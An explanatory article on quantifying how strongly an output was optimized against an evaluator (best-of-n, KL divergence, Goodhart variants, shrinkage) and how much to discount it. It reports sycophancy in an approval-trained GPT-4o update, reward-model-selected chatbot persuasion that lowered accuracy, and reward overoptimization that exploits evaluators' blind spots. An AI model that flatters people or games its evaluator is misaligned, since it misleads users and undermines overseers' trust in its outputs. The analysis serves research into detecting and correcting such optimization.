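# Measuring how strongly an output has been optimized against its evaluator, and how much to discount it

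## Why an output's selection history bears on trust

Optimization against an evaluator is any search for outputs that a judge will rate highly. The judge may be a person, a software test or a trained model. The search may involve drawing many candidates and keeping the best-rated one, or training a system until most of its outputs rate well. Because judges make mistakes, the search finds outputs that the judge overrates as well as good ones. Economists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have studied how the gap between rating and quality changes as the search intensifies, and some have proposed ways to measure the search's strength. The practical question is whether a person who knows that strength can work out how much to discount her own good opinion of an output.

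Suppose a reader is convinced by an AI system's argument that her town should close its main street to cars, and then learns how the text came about. Exactly the same words could have been the system's first draft. They could have been the one draft out of 64 that a second model, which predicts readers' approval, rated highest. Or the system could have written them in one go after long training with readers' approval as the reward.

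Researchers have already built something close to the 64-draft version. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran survey experiments in which chatbots tried to change British adults' political opinions. Some conditions used a reward model, which scores outputs in place of a person. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. On open-source models, this method raised the average shift by 2.32 percentage points. Across the experiments as a whole, the training and prompting methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate.

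OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a well-known case of training on approval. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The small number of users in trials had liked it, and only some expert testers had said it felt "slightly" off. The company began withdrawing the update within days. It suspects that several changes together caused the problem and that the click data likely amplified it.

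### What the history adds when the text stays the same

The selection history matters when the reader has no outside facts for checking the argument about the street, such as what happened to trade and traffic in similar towns. She then has only her own impression to go on, and the search selected for arguments that make a favourable impression. The history doesn't change whether the argument is sound, and if she could look up those facts, she would do better to use them.

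Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, uses a coin to show how selection changes evidence in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. The coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. We can calculate the probability for three such rules. If the speaker had chosen those three flips beforehand, it is 8/9 (about 89%). If he was going to name every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability drops to about 6%. If he wants the coin to look heads-biased and will name any three heads he can find, the listener learns only that there were at least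 three, and the probability is about 59%.

The same reasoning applies to the street. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of every hundred first drafts, twenty convince the reader because the case is sound, and one convinces her because it hits a blind spot in how people weigh arguments. She cannot tell the two kinds apart, so when a first draft convinces her, the chance that it is a blind-spot draft is 1 in 21, or about 5%. Now suppose that the approval model picks the top-ranked of 64 drafts and always ranks blind-spot drafts above sound ones. There is a 47% chance that the 64 include at least one blind-spot draft, and if they do, the model selects one. If long training has made such drafts the system's normal output, nearly every convincing text she gets from it will be a blind-spot draft.

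The result depends heavily on how the approval model ranks the drafts. If it rated blind-spot drafts no higher than sound ones, the figure for the best of 64 would return to about 5%, and the other 63 drafts would be no cause for worry. The reader would also learn nothing from the number 64 if she could grade the text as finely as the approval model does and knew how often drafts with that exact grade are sound. The count is useful because "convincing" is a coarse verdict, and she doesn't know what else contributed to it.

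### The terms

The evaluator is the person, model or test whose judgment the selection or training aims to satisfy. In the example, the evaluator is the reader, and the approval model stands in for her during the search. The evaluator's score is the rating the evaluator gives an output. Many authors call it the proxy score because it substitutes for the true value, which is harder to observe. The true value is how good the output is by the standard the evaluator is supposed to track. For the argument about the street, that standard might be whether the stated reasons are accurate and support the conclusion.

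The base policy is the distribution of outputs before the optimization being measured, which here means the drafts the system would write if nobody picked among them. Every measure of optimization depends on the choice of base policy. For example, if a system has already had long approval training, counting the 64 drafts it wrote accounts for the selection among them but not for the effect of that training.

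The discount is how far we expect an output's true value to fall below the evaluator's score, given what we know about how the output was selected. If the reader rates the argument 8 out of 10, and arguments with the same rating and selection history average 6 when checked carefully, the discount is 2 points.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a shortfall of this kind, though between two models. A large reward model stood in for true value, and smaller ones trained on its judgments supplied the score. They point out that this leaves out another source of error, the mismatch between what human raters choose and what they actually want, as when a rater picks an answer that only appears to match her intent. OpenAI also sets this mismatch aside in a post on the mathematics of optimizing a proxy, but it is most of the problem for the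 reader of the street argument.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

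- *Regressional*: picking for a high score also picks for whatever noise separates the score from true value. A team that drafts basketball players on height alone, an example from Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), gets players who are on average less good than their height suggests.
- *Extremal*: selection pushes outputs into a region where the old relation between score and true value no longer holds. Gao and colleagues imagine a reward model whose training examples all link longer answers with better ones, so that it goes on rewarding length after length has stopped helping.
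- *Causal*: someone intervenes to raise the score in a way that does not carry through to the goal. A teacher who alters the recorded grades has taught nobody anything.
- *Adversarial*: another party, with goals of its own, takes advantage of the evaluator's reliance on the score. In a story about colonial India that may be legend, the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

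A discount copes with some of these errors much better than with others. Regressional error is the mild case, since Gao and colleagues show that if it were the only kind present, with well-behaved noise, true value would keep rising with the score, just more slowly. They observed true value rise and then fall, which they attributed mostly to extremal error. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal error as harder to anticipate, because the behaviour changes sharply as optimization increases. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in their formal setting that whether optimizing too far is merely useless or actually harmful depends on how the largest discrepancies between score and goal are distributed.

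Causal error may occur with very little optimization. David Manheim's *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* describes someone who wants to get as much water as possible into a cup, moves the cup next to a wall to catch more, and breaks it against the wall. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to produce adversarial error, and warned that their results might stop holding once models could produce it.

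The argument about the street could go wrong in more than one of these ways at once. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, for both human and AI persuaders. The data don't show whether this is because more claims give people more chances to meet an argument that moves them, or because people take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If the second explanation is even partly right, an approval model will tend to favour drafts with many claims, and the winner of 64 may go well past the point where more claims improve the case. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, selection with a reward model did raise the number of claims made by open-source models, by a little over one per conversation.

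### Three ways to respond

The reader could judge the content and ignore its origin. Yudkowsky argues for something close to this in *Argument Screens Off Authority*. A famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. Before hearing any arguments, a listener might give the geologist's claim a 90% chance of being true and the boy's 10%. If both then present equally good, full technical arguments with references that check out, their standing hardly matters, because it was only evidence of whether good arguments existed, and the listener now has the arguments. In symbols, P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument). Selection history ought to become irrelevant in the same way, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether a computer found it on the first attempt or the millionth.

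Yudkowsky adds that the listener must be able to follow the arguments; otherwise they are "just impressive noises". He also grants that a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence, so hearing the stated case never removes the need for authority entirely. Both points apply to the street example. The reader can check whether a cited figure is right, but she is much less able to notice a consideration that 63 rejected drafts mentioned and the winning draft left out.

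Or she could distrust whatever someone has optimized against her. The blogger Scott Alexander describes a version of this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on Slate Star Codex. He says that if someone gives him a good argument for radically rewriting ancient history, he will agree that it makes complete sense and then refuse to change his mind. He reasons in Bayesian terms that if false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, being convinced by an argument is no evidence that it is true. This position deserves to be taken seriously when the argument comes from a system trained for a long time on approval.

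Discounting outputs because they were selected has drawbacks, though. Yudkowsky warns that "that argument was filtered" can become an excuse for dismissing anything unwelcome, and a person who already knows the best arguments on both sides has little reason to apply the discount. Selection also finds good outputs. In WebGPT, a system that browsed the web to answer questions, OpenAI found that keeping the best of four answers brought a significant gain in human preference. A reader who rejected all selected outputs would have rejected those answers too, although the reliability of human preference is itself in doubt here.

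The remaining option is to discount each text in proportion to how much it was optimized. She would then take the first draft nearly at face value, discount the pick of 64 by some amount, and discount the approval-trained text by however much its training warrants. The essay *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) gives the basic reason not to dismiss optimized text entirely. For many false claims, an arguer with ordinary resources cannot come up with a convincing case, so a convincing case still favours the claim being true. This argument is weaker when the arguer has more than ordinary resources, as does one who can write 64 drafts and test each on a model of the audience. An arguer with long training on approval has more still. Proportional discounting is an attempt to quantify that difference, and at its extremes it becomes one or the other of the rival responses.

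### What a proportional discount needs

Discounting a score for optimization requires a measure of how much optimization took place. When someone picks the best of 64 drafts, the drafts are easy to count, and researchers often convert such counts into bits of selection. Long training has no obvious count. Manheim quotes his co-author Scott Garrabrant, who doubted that drawing many samples and keeping the best is a good model of most optimization. Training moves step by step towards higher-scoring outputs without trying most of the alternatives. Manheim adds that a long search may only be an inefficient one. The common substitute for a count is KL divergence, which measures how far a system's outputs have moved from the base policy. Gao and colleagues found that it gives clean trends within any one method of optimization, but they advise against using it to compare methods, which a reader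 would have to do to judge whether long training is more worrying than selection from 64 drafts. A system can move far from the base policy in ways that don't affect the score, or move only slightly in a way that affects it a great deal.

It also needs the relation between that quantity and the evaluator's error to be stable across settings. When Hackenburg and colleagues applied their 12-candidate procedure to models that commercial developers had already trained extensively, persuasion rose by an average of 0.63 points, compared with 2.32 for the open-source models. The effect on people differed by a factor of nearly four even though the number of candidates per turn was the same. They suggest that the commercial models' replies varied less, which left the reward model less to choose between. These figures don't measure how much of each gain came from misleading people, and that share may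 differ between the two groups of models.

Finally, the reader needs access to the history. In the example she simply learns it, but people who used ChatGPT in the last week of April 2025 saw the model's replies without any account of the new reward signal. OpenAI published one on 2 May, after it had withdrawn the update. Even a truthful label such as "best of 64" may cover only part of the selection. If whoever posted the street argument had first tried ten different prompts and kept the result that friends liked best, the label would still be accurate, but the reader would discount the argument too little.

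## Counting candidates, bits and KL divergence

The conversions from a number of candidates to bits of selection or KL divergence rest on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

All these measures describe how optimization changes the probabilities of outputs. An output's density ratio is its probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the base policy. KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over outputs sampled from the optimized policy. Natural logarithms, written "log" here, give the divergence in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits.

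### Keeping the first draft that passes

The simplest case is a person who sets a standard, draws drafts until one meets it, and keeps that one. Let S be the set of drafts that meet the standard and P(S) the share of base-policy drafts that fall in S. Drafts outside S now have no chance of appearing. Drafts inside S keep their relative frequencies, and each becomes 1/P(S) times likelier, so that the probabilities still add up to one. The density ratio is the same for every draft the person could end up with, so the average is simply its logarithm:

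KL = log(1/P(S)) = −log P(S)

OpenAI uses this case to explain why KL divergence measures "how much optimization we have done". With base-2 logarithms, the divergence equals the number of bits of selection. If one draft in 64 passes, that is 6 bits, or 4.16 nats.

The formula does not include the number of drafts drawn. If each draft has a one-in-64 chance of meeting the standard, the accepted draft comes from the same distribution whether it was the first drawn or the 200th. The discount depends on how strict the standard was, and a count of 200 is useful only as evidence that it was probably strict.

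### Best of n

Best-of-n sampling fixes the number of drafts, but the score needed to win varies between batches because the winner only has to beat the other drafts in its batch. A draft's rank, u, is the share of base-policy drafts that the evaluator scores lower. We assume for now that no two drafts tie.

1. A single base-policy draft is equally likely to land at any rank between 0 and 1, so it ranks below u with probability u.
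2. All n drafts rank below u with probability u^n. That is also the probability that the winner ranks below u.
3. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank, n·u^(n−1). A single draft has density 1 everywhere, so n·u^(n−1) is also the density ratio of a draft at rank u. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) includes a proof of this ratio for a very general class of output spaces.
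4. The logarithm of the ratio is log n + (n−1)·log u. Among winners, log u averages −1/n, the value of the integral of n·u^(n−1)·log u from 0 to 1.

Putting the average into step 4 gives the standard formula:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

| n | KL in nats | KL in bits | log2 n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 2 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.58 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.52 | 9.97 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 15.9 |

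The nats differ from log2 n partly because of units, and the third column removes that part of the difference. The rest is the term (n−1)/n, which approaches one nat, or 1.44 bits, as n grows. For n = 64, log2 n would be right if the best draft always came from the top 1/64 of drafts, with every draft in that group equally likely. OpenAI calls this guess roughly correct, but about 36% of the time none of the 64 drafts reaches the top 1/64, and the best one comes from further down. The 6-bit procedure in the previous section guarantees a draft from the top 1/64 by drawing until one turns up.

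The formula uses n but not the scores, because only the candidates' ranking affects the KL divergence. A batch of near-equal replies therefore counts the same as a batch with one outstanding reply. In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, choosing among 12 candidate replies amounts to 1.57 nats per turn for any model whose replies don't tie, even though the open-source models gained far more from this selection than the commercial ones.

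KL divergence also grows slowly with n. Doubling a large n adds about 0.69 nats, which is why OpenAI considers best-of-n suitable only for small amounts of optimization.

### When drafts repeat or tie

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound and that the true KL divergence can be far lower. Many researchers, including Gao and colleagues, had used the formula as an exact value.

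Their example is a model with two possible outputs, 0 and 1, each with probability one half. The evaluator prefers 1. Best-of-n returns 0 only if every draw is 0, which happens with probability 1/2^n. As n grows, the policy approaches always returning 1, which doubles that output's original probability. The true KL divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, which is about 0.69 nats, or one bit. At n = 4 it is 0.46 nats where the formula gives 0.64, and at n = 60,000 it is still 0.69 where the formula gives 10. Once the draws are almost certain to include the preferred output, further draws change almost nothing. With more possible outputs, the true KL levels off later, at minus the logarithm of the top output's base probability.

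Ties in the score have a similar effect even when all the drafts differ. In the earlier street example, 21 of every hundred first drafts convinced the reader. Suppose she sorts the 64 drafts herself, only into convincing and unconvincing, and picks a convincing one at random. However many drafts she reads, the KL cannot exceed −log 0.21, or 1.56 nats, which is the KL from keeping the first convincing draft.

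Beirami and colleagues show that if no single output has a base probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL by at most 2n(n−1)δ. With δ at one in a million, the error is below 0.01 nats at n = 64, but at n = 1,000 the bound is 2 nats, which is too loose to be much use. A language model asked for a long argument will hardly ever produce the same text twice, so the formula should be close for the street example. It can be badly wrong for multiple-choice answers, or for any task where a few short outputs have most of the probability.

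For such cases they propose an estimator that uses the winner's probability under the base policy, written ε. When nε is tiny, repeats are unlikely and the estimator is close to log n − (n−1)/n. When nε is large, it is close to −log ε. They conjecture that its average never falls below the true KL. The conjecture held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests, but they have not proved it.

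A small change to the selection rule also means that n no longer determines the KL divergence. Soft best-of-n picks a candidate at random, favouring higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, calculated exact KL values for this rule in a toy example with eight outputs. They kept the base policy and the range of scores fixed and changed only which outputs scored well. The KL divergence was fairly small when the high scores went to outputs that the base policy already produced often, and much larger when they went to rare outputs.

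Phan and colleagues also give a simple upper estimate of the KL, which is log N minus the entropy of the lottery's weights for each batch of N candidates, averaged over many batches. The result is close to log N if the lottery nearly always picks one candidate, and zero if all candidates have equal chances. They prove that the average is never below the true KL, and that it exceeds the KL an unlimited supply of candidates would produce by less than log 2.

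### Other ways to measure the change

KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when the probability of a rare output changes a lot. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives bounds on several other measures of the distance between the best-of-n policy and the base policy. The last column of the table gives their values for n = 64.

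| Measure | What it captures | Upper bound for best-of-n | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | log of the density ratio, averaged over selected outputs | log n − (n−1)/n | 3.17 nats |
| Forward KL | log of the inverse ratio, averaged over base-policy outputs | n − 1 − log n | 58.8 nats |
| Chi-squared | squared distance of the ratio from 1, averaged over base-policy outputs | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 31.3 |
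| Total variation | largest change in the probability of any event | (1/n)^(1/(n−1)) − (1/n)^(n/(n−1)) | 0.92 |
| Hellinger distance | squared distance of the ratio's square root from 1, averaged over base-policy outputs | 2(1−√n)²/(n+1) | 1.51 |
| Rényi divergence of order α | a family that gives high ratios more weight as α grows | log(n^α/(α(n−1)+1))/(α−1) | 3.47 nats at α = 2 |

Selecting the best of 64 makes only the top 6.4% of drafts more likely and makes all the others rarer. A first draft falls in that top group 6.4% of the time, and the best of 64 does so 98.5% of the time. The difference of 92 percentage points is the figure in the total-variation row. Forward KL is so large because it averages over ordinary first drafts, and best-of-64 makes most of those almost impossible.

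Mroueh's proof replaces each rank u with −log(1−u), which turns a random draft into an exponential random variable. The winner is then the largest of n such variables, and its KL divergence from a single one is exactly log n − (n−1)/n. Converting back to scores and texts can merge distinct cases, which can only lower the KL divergence. If the possible outputs form a continuum and no two share a score, nothing merges and the formula is exact.

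In the last row, as α grows without limit, the bound tends to log n. This limit of the Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the largest density ratio, so best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as before. This also follows directly, because an output can win only if it appears in at least one of the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n times its base probability. The same argument holds for a whole class of outputs, and ties don't affect it. In the street example, 1% of first drafts exploited a blind spot, so the best of 64 could do so at most 64% of the time. The actual figure was 47%, because some batches contain several such drafts.

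A KL figure alone does not set such a ceiling. Suppose training raises one text's probability from one in five million to one in five and leaves the proportions among all other texts unchanged. The KL divergence is about 2.6 nats, less than the 3.17 of best-of-64, yet that text is now a million times as likely.

### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model step by step so that outputs with high scores become more probable. Researchers compare the trained model directly with the model it started from, because there is no final batch of candidates to count. Computing the exact KL divergence between the two models would require a sum over every text the model could write. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual workaround.

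A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the density ratio is a sum over tokens. Researchers sample texts from the trained model and look up each token's probability under both models. They add up the log ratios within each text, then average over texts. This requires access to both models' probabilities, which an outside reader seldom has.

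The per-token terms add up, so the KL divergence of the whole text grows with its length. An average shift of 0.02 nats per token is hardly visible in any one word, but over 500 tokens it comes to 10 nats. A report should therefore state whether a KL figure is per token or for the whole text.

The plain log ratio, which Shah and colleagues call K1, is noisy because many tokens give a negative value even though the true divergence cannot be negative. An alternative, K3, uses r − 1 − log r, where r is the starting model's probability for the token divided by the trained model's. For example, if there are two possible tokens, the trained model might give each a probability of one half, while the starting model gives them one quarter and three quarters. The K1 values are then 0.69 and −0.41, and the K3 values are 0.19 and 0.09. Both pairs average 0.14 nats, the true KL, but the K3 values are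 much closer together.

Developers also use these estimates during training, as a penalty meant to keep the model near its starting point. An estimator that is right on average can still push the model in the wrong direction. Shah and colleagues show that if developers put K1 directly into the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, its average pull on the model is zero. In their experiments, this sometimes made training unstable. Subtracting K1 from the reward instead gave the correct pull and stable training. Adding K3 to the loss, a common choice, trained stably but gave a biased pull. So a developer's statement that it trained a system "with a KL penalty" is weak evidence of how far the system moved, and measuring the finished model is safer.

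In the settings OpenAI had studied when it wrote its post, such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before true value began to fall. Best-of-n needs around 60,000 candidates to reach the same divergence (last row of the table of n). The two are equivalent only in distance, since Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods by KL.

### Using one pool of drafts for every n

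To work out how much to discount a best-of-n winner, we need the average true value of winners at several values of n. The obvious method is to run best-of-n repeatedly and check each winner, which takes 64 drafts per check at n = 64.

OpenAI describes a method that takes less compute, which its researchers used for WebGPT. They draw a single pool of N drafts, with N at least as large as any n of interest, and sort it by the evaluator's score from worst to best. The draft in position i has the highest score in a batch of n if the other n−1 members all come from the i−1 drafts below it. This happens in C(i−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) possible batches, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. That fraction is the draft's weight, and the weighted average of the drafts' true values estimates the result of best-of-n.

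In an invented example, an evaluator scores five drafts, and careful checking finds their true values. Ordered from the evaluator's lowest score to its highest, the true values are 4, 5, 7, 8 and 3, so the top-scoring draft is the worst of the five.

| n | Weights, from lowest to highest score | Estimated true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 5.5 |
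| 3 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 3.0 |

Five checks give a whole curve, including the point where selection starts to do harm. The estimates are right on average at every n but less reliable as n approaches N. The last row depends on a single draft, and another pool of five might have had an honest winner. The method also needs a true value for each draft in the pool. For the street argument, someone would have to check the facts and reasoning of every draft.

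### Where "bits of optimization" comes from

Measuring optimization in bits goes back at least to two essays Yudkowsky published in autumn 2008. In *Optimization* (2008), he starts from the fact that only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange a Toyota Corolla's atoms would give a working car. He proposes finding the fraction of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved. The optimization power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction. A process with 20 bits can hit a one-in-a-million target. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) presents the same quantity as a measure of surprise, or how improbable an outcome that good would be without optimization.

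Yudkowsky's measure applies to a single outcome after the fact, whereas KL divergence describes a procedure. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) connects the two by averaging Yudkowsky's measure over all the outcomes that an action might lead to. For drafts ranked by an evaluator, this average is 1.44 bits even without any selection, because a random draft still outranks some others. For the best of 64 drafts, it is 6.84 bits, compared with 6 bits by log2 n and 4.58 bits of KL divergence. A claim of "6 bits of optimization" is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker explains the calculation.

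Readers of the 2008 essays raised objections that also apply to selected texts. One reader compared the measure to a p-value, because it counts every outcome at least as good as the observed one, when the evidence lies in the observed outcome itself. If every optimizer in question would reach at least 100 bits, he argued, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that no optimizer produced it. Best-of-64 selection is a milder case. A draft at the 90th percentile has 3.3 bits by Yudkowsky's measure, but its density ratio is 64 × 0.9^63, or about 0.08, so it is about twelve times more likely to appear as a first draft than as the winner of 64.

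Another reader complained that the measure leaves out the number of trials. Yudkowsky keeps effort separate in his replies and notes. To measure intelligence, he suggests dividing optimization power by the resources used. This separation seems right for the discount, since an inefficient search for a one-in-a-million draft produces the same kind of draft as an efficient search with the same standard.

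Choosing the distribution to compare against is harder. Yudkowsky measures bits relative to a prior distribution over outcomes, and a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same outcome can represent very different amounts of optimization. In the street example, any grammatical paragraph is extremely improbable compared with random letters, but it may involve no selection at all compared with what a heavily trained model normally writes. KL divergence depends on the base policy in the same way.

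By 2019 the phrase had a looser meaning. *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* quotes Garrabrant as using "n bits of optimization" to mean sampling 2^n points and keeping the best. By the formula for KL, this overstates the divergence by up to 1.44 bits, a small error. Garrabrant's doubt that sampling resembles most optimization is more serious, and it is part of why Manheim came to find Yudkowsky's measure less helpful. A very fine search of a small region may miss far better outcomes that a coarser search finds elsewhere. Manheim thought the coarser search was clearly more powerful but did not know how to express that in Yudkowsky's terms. He suggested extreme scores and extreme inputs as warning signs.

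The difficulty grows with the amount of optimization. A training run that reaches a KL divergence of 20 nats has the same divergence as picking the best of about 1.3 billion drafts. Nobody drew those drafts, though, and the training may have found kinds of high-scoring text that random drawing would almost never produce.

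## How large the discount is when the evaluator's errors are random

Regressional error is the easiest of the four forms of Goodhart's law to calculate. We assume that the evaluator's score is the true value plus a random error, which averages zero and is independent of the true value. We also assume that both the errors and the true values of the base policy's drafts are normally distributed. Real evaluators' errors are less regular, but this simple case shows which parts of a selection history should affect the discount.

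### Splitting a score into value and error

Choose units so that the true value of first drafts averages 0 and has variance 1, and let σ² be the variance of the error. Suppose a draft gets score s. By Bayes' rule, the probability that its true value is v is proportional to how common v is among first drafts, times how likely an error of s − v is:

exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(s − v)²/(2σ²))

Collecting the terms in v gives another normal distribution, and its mean is

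expected true value = s/(1 + σ²)

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because the estimate moves from the score towards the average value of a first draft. The discount is the score minus the estimate, or s·σ²/(1 + σ²). If the true values of first drafts have mean m and variance τ², the same steps give an estimate of m + (s − m)·τ²/(τ² + σ²).

When value and error vary equally, σ² is 1 and half the score is error. The score is then the sum of two quantities with identical distributions, so there is no reason to attribute more of it to one than to the other.

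For the best of 64 drafts, we also need the winner's average score. First drafts' scores have variance 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of 64 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.3 on average. About 1.66 of this is true value and 1.66 is error. With four drafts, the winner averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean and scores 1.46, of which 0.73 is true value and 0.73 is error.

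| Drafts | Error variance | Winner's average score | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 2.6 | 2.10 | 0.52 |
| 64 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 64 | 4 | 5.2 | 1.05 | 4.19 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

In the three rows for 64 drafts, a less accurate evaluator gives the draft it selects a higher score, but that draft is worse. The discount ranges from 0.52 to 4.19 even though the number of drafts is the same. In this model, adding drafts always increases the true value of the one selected, but by diminishing amounts. That pattern can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that occasional errors are enormous.

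### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts know this effect from choices between investments. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that if someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate is too high on average, even when each estimate alone is unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of which is error. With 30 options, it averages about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011).

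The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because a better option can win on merit. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported, and they published corrected figures in 2007 after finding an error in their simulation. With true values spaced one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. With a spacing of two standard deviations, the best option wins 92% of the time, but the winner's estimate is still too high by 0.21 on average.

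The statistician Andrew Gelman published a similar result for decision trees in 2007 with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), he stresses that the curse is being too optimistic about a sensible choice. If every draft's error has the same variance, shrinkage adjusts the scores without changing their order, so the reader of the street argument should still take the top draft.

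Shrinkage can change the ranking of drafts when some are harder to judge than others. Suppose a draft based on local traffic counts scores 2, with an error variance of 0.25, and a draft based on predictions about shoppers' habits scores 5, with an error variance of 4. Shrinkage reduces their scores to 1.6 and 1.0, so the first draft now ranks higher. Smith and Winkler therefore recommend applying Bayes' rule to all the estimates before choosing.

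Companies can use such corrections when they have plenty of past results to learn from. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that its method reduced bias more than existing ones in simulations and in real evaluations at Meta, even when the data departed substantially from the method's assumptions.

### Why the number of candidates drops out

Under the assumptions so far, the best of 64 drafts should get the same discount as a first draft with the same score, although a larger discount may seem natural. About one first draft in 100 scores 3.3 or more. If the reader has a first draft that scored 3.3 and another draft that scored 3.3 and was the best of 64, she should expect a true value of 1.65 from each.

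The proof takes four steps.

1. Each draft has a true value and a score, and the drafts are independent of one another. Let g(s) be the average true value of base-policy drafts that score s. To say that the relation between score and value is known means that the reader knows g.
2. Suppose she sees all n scores. The scores alone determine the winner, so being told which draft won gives her no further information.
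3. The losing drafts' scores say nothing about the winner's true value, because the drafts are independent. Her expectation for a winner with score s is therefore g(s).
4. This is the answer whatever the losing scores were, so it is also the answer when she sees only the winner's score. It doesn't contain n.

The proof doesn't require normal distributions. That assumption is needed only for the formula g(s) = s/(1 + σ²). The number of candidates affects the discount only through the score. A longer search usually produces a higher score, and a higher score contains more error.

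Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid's*, showed this with simulated drug screening. Each run had ten treatments, with an error variance four times the variance of the true effects, so the formula predicts that a treatment's expected true effect rises by 0.2 for each unit of measured effect. He found a slope of 0.19 in 500 runs where he picked a treatment at random, and 0.20 in another 500 where he picked the one with the highest measurement. The treatments picked for their high measurements had larger true effects on average, but at any given measurement, the expected true effect was the same in both groups.

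### The argument over Dawid's paradox

Philip Dawid drew attention to the result in a 1994 paper, *Selection Paradoxes of Bayesian Inference*, because it conflicts with a common statistical practice. Frequentist statisticians judge a method by how it would perform over many repetitions with the true values held fixed. By that standard, someone who reports the highest of several estimates must correct for having picked it. A Bayesian updates a prior distribution, which states how probable each true value was before the data came in. Dawid noted that a Bayesian's conclusion about an option is the same whether she chose it in advance or because it had the highest estimate. He accepted the logic but was suspicious of the priors, arguing that the standard ones for such problems have "an unreasonable determinism property".

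Part of the disagreement comes from averaging over different things. The disappointment of 0.85 is an average over possible scores with the true values fixed at zero, while the shrinkage formula averages over possible true values with the score fixed. Smith and Winkler, in a passage quoted by a commenter on Muehlhauser's essay, favour the second calculation for decisions because the person choosing knows the estimates but not the true values. The same applies to someone reading a convincing text.

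The suspicion about priors is harder to answer. Senn explains the "determinism" by pointing out that a person who states a normal prior with a definite mean and variance claims to know the whole population of true values, as if she had already measured an enormous number of treatments very precisely. Nine more treatments can't add anything to that. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, remarks that a prior may be vague about the treatment in question and still be "infinitely informative" about itself. Few readers know the population of AI-written arguments well enough to justify such a prior.

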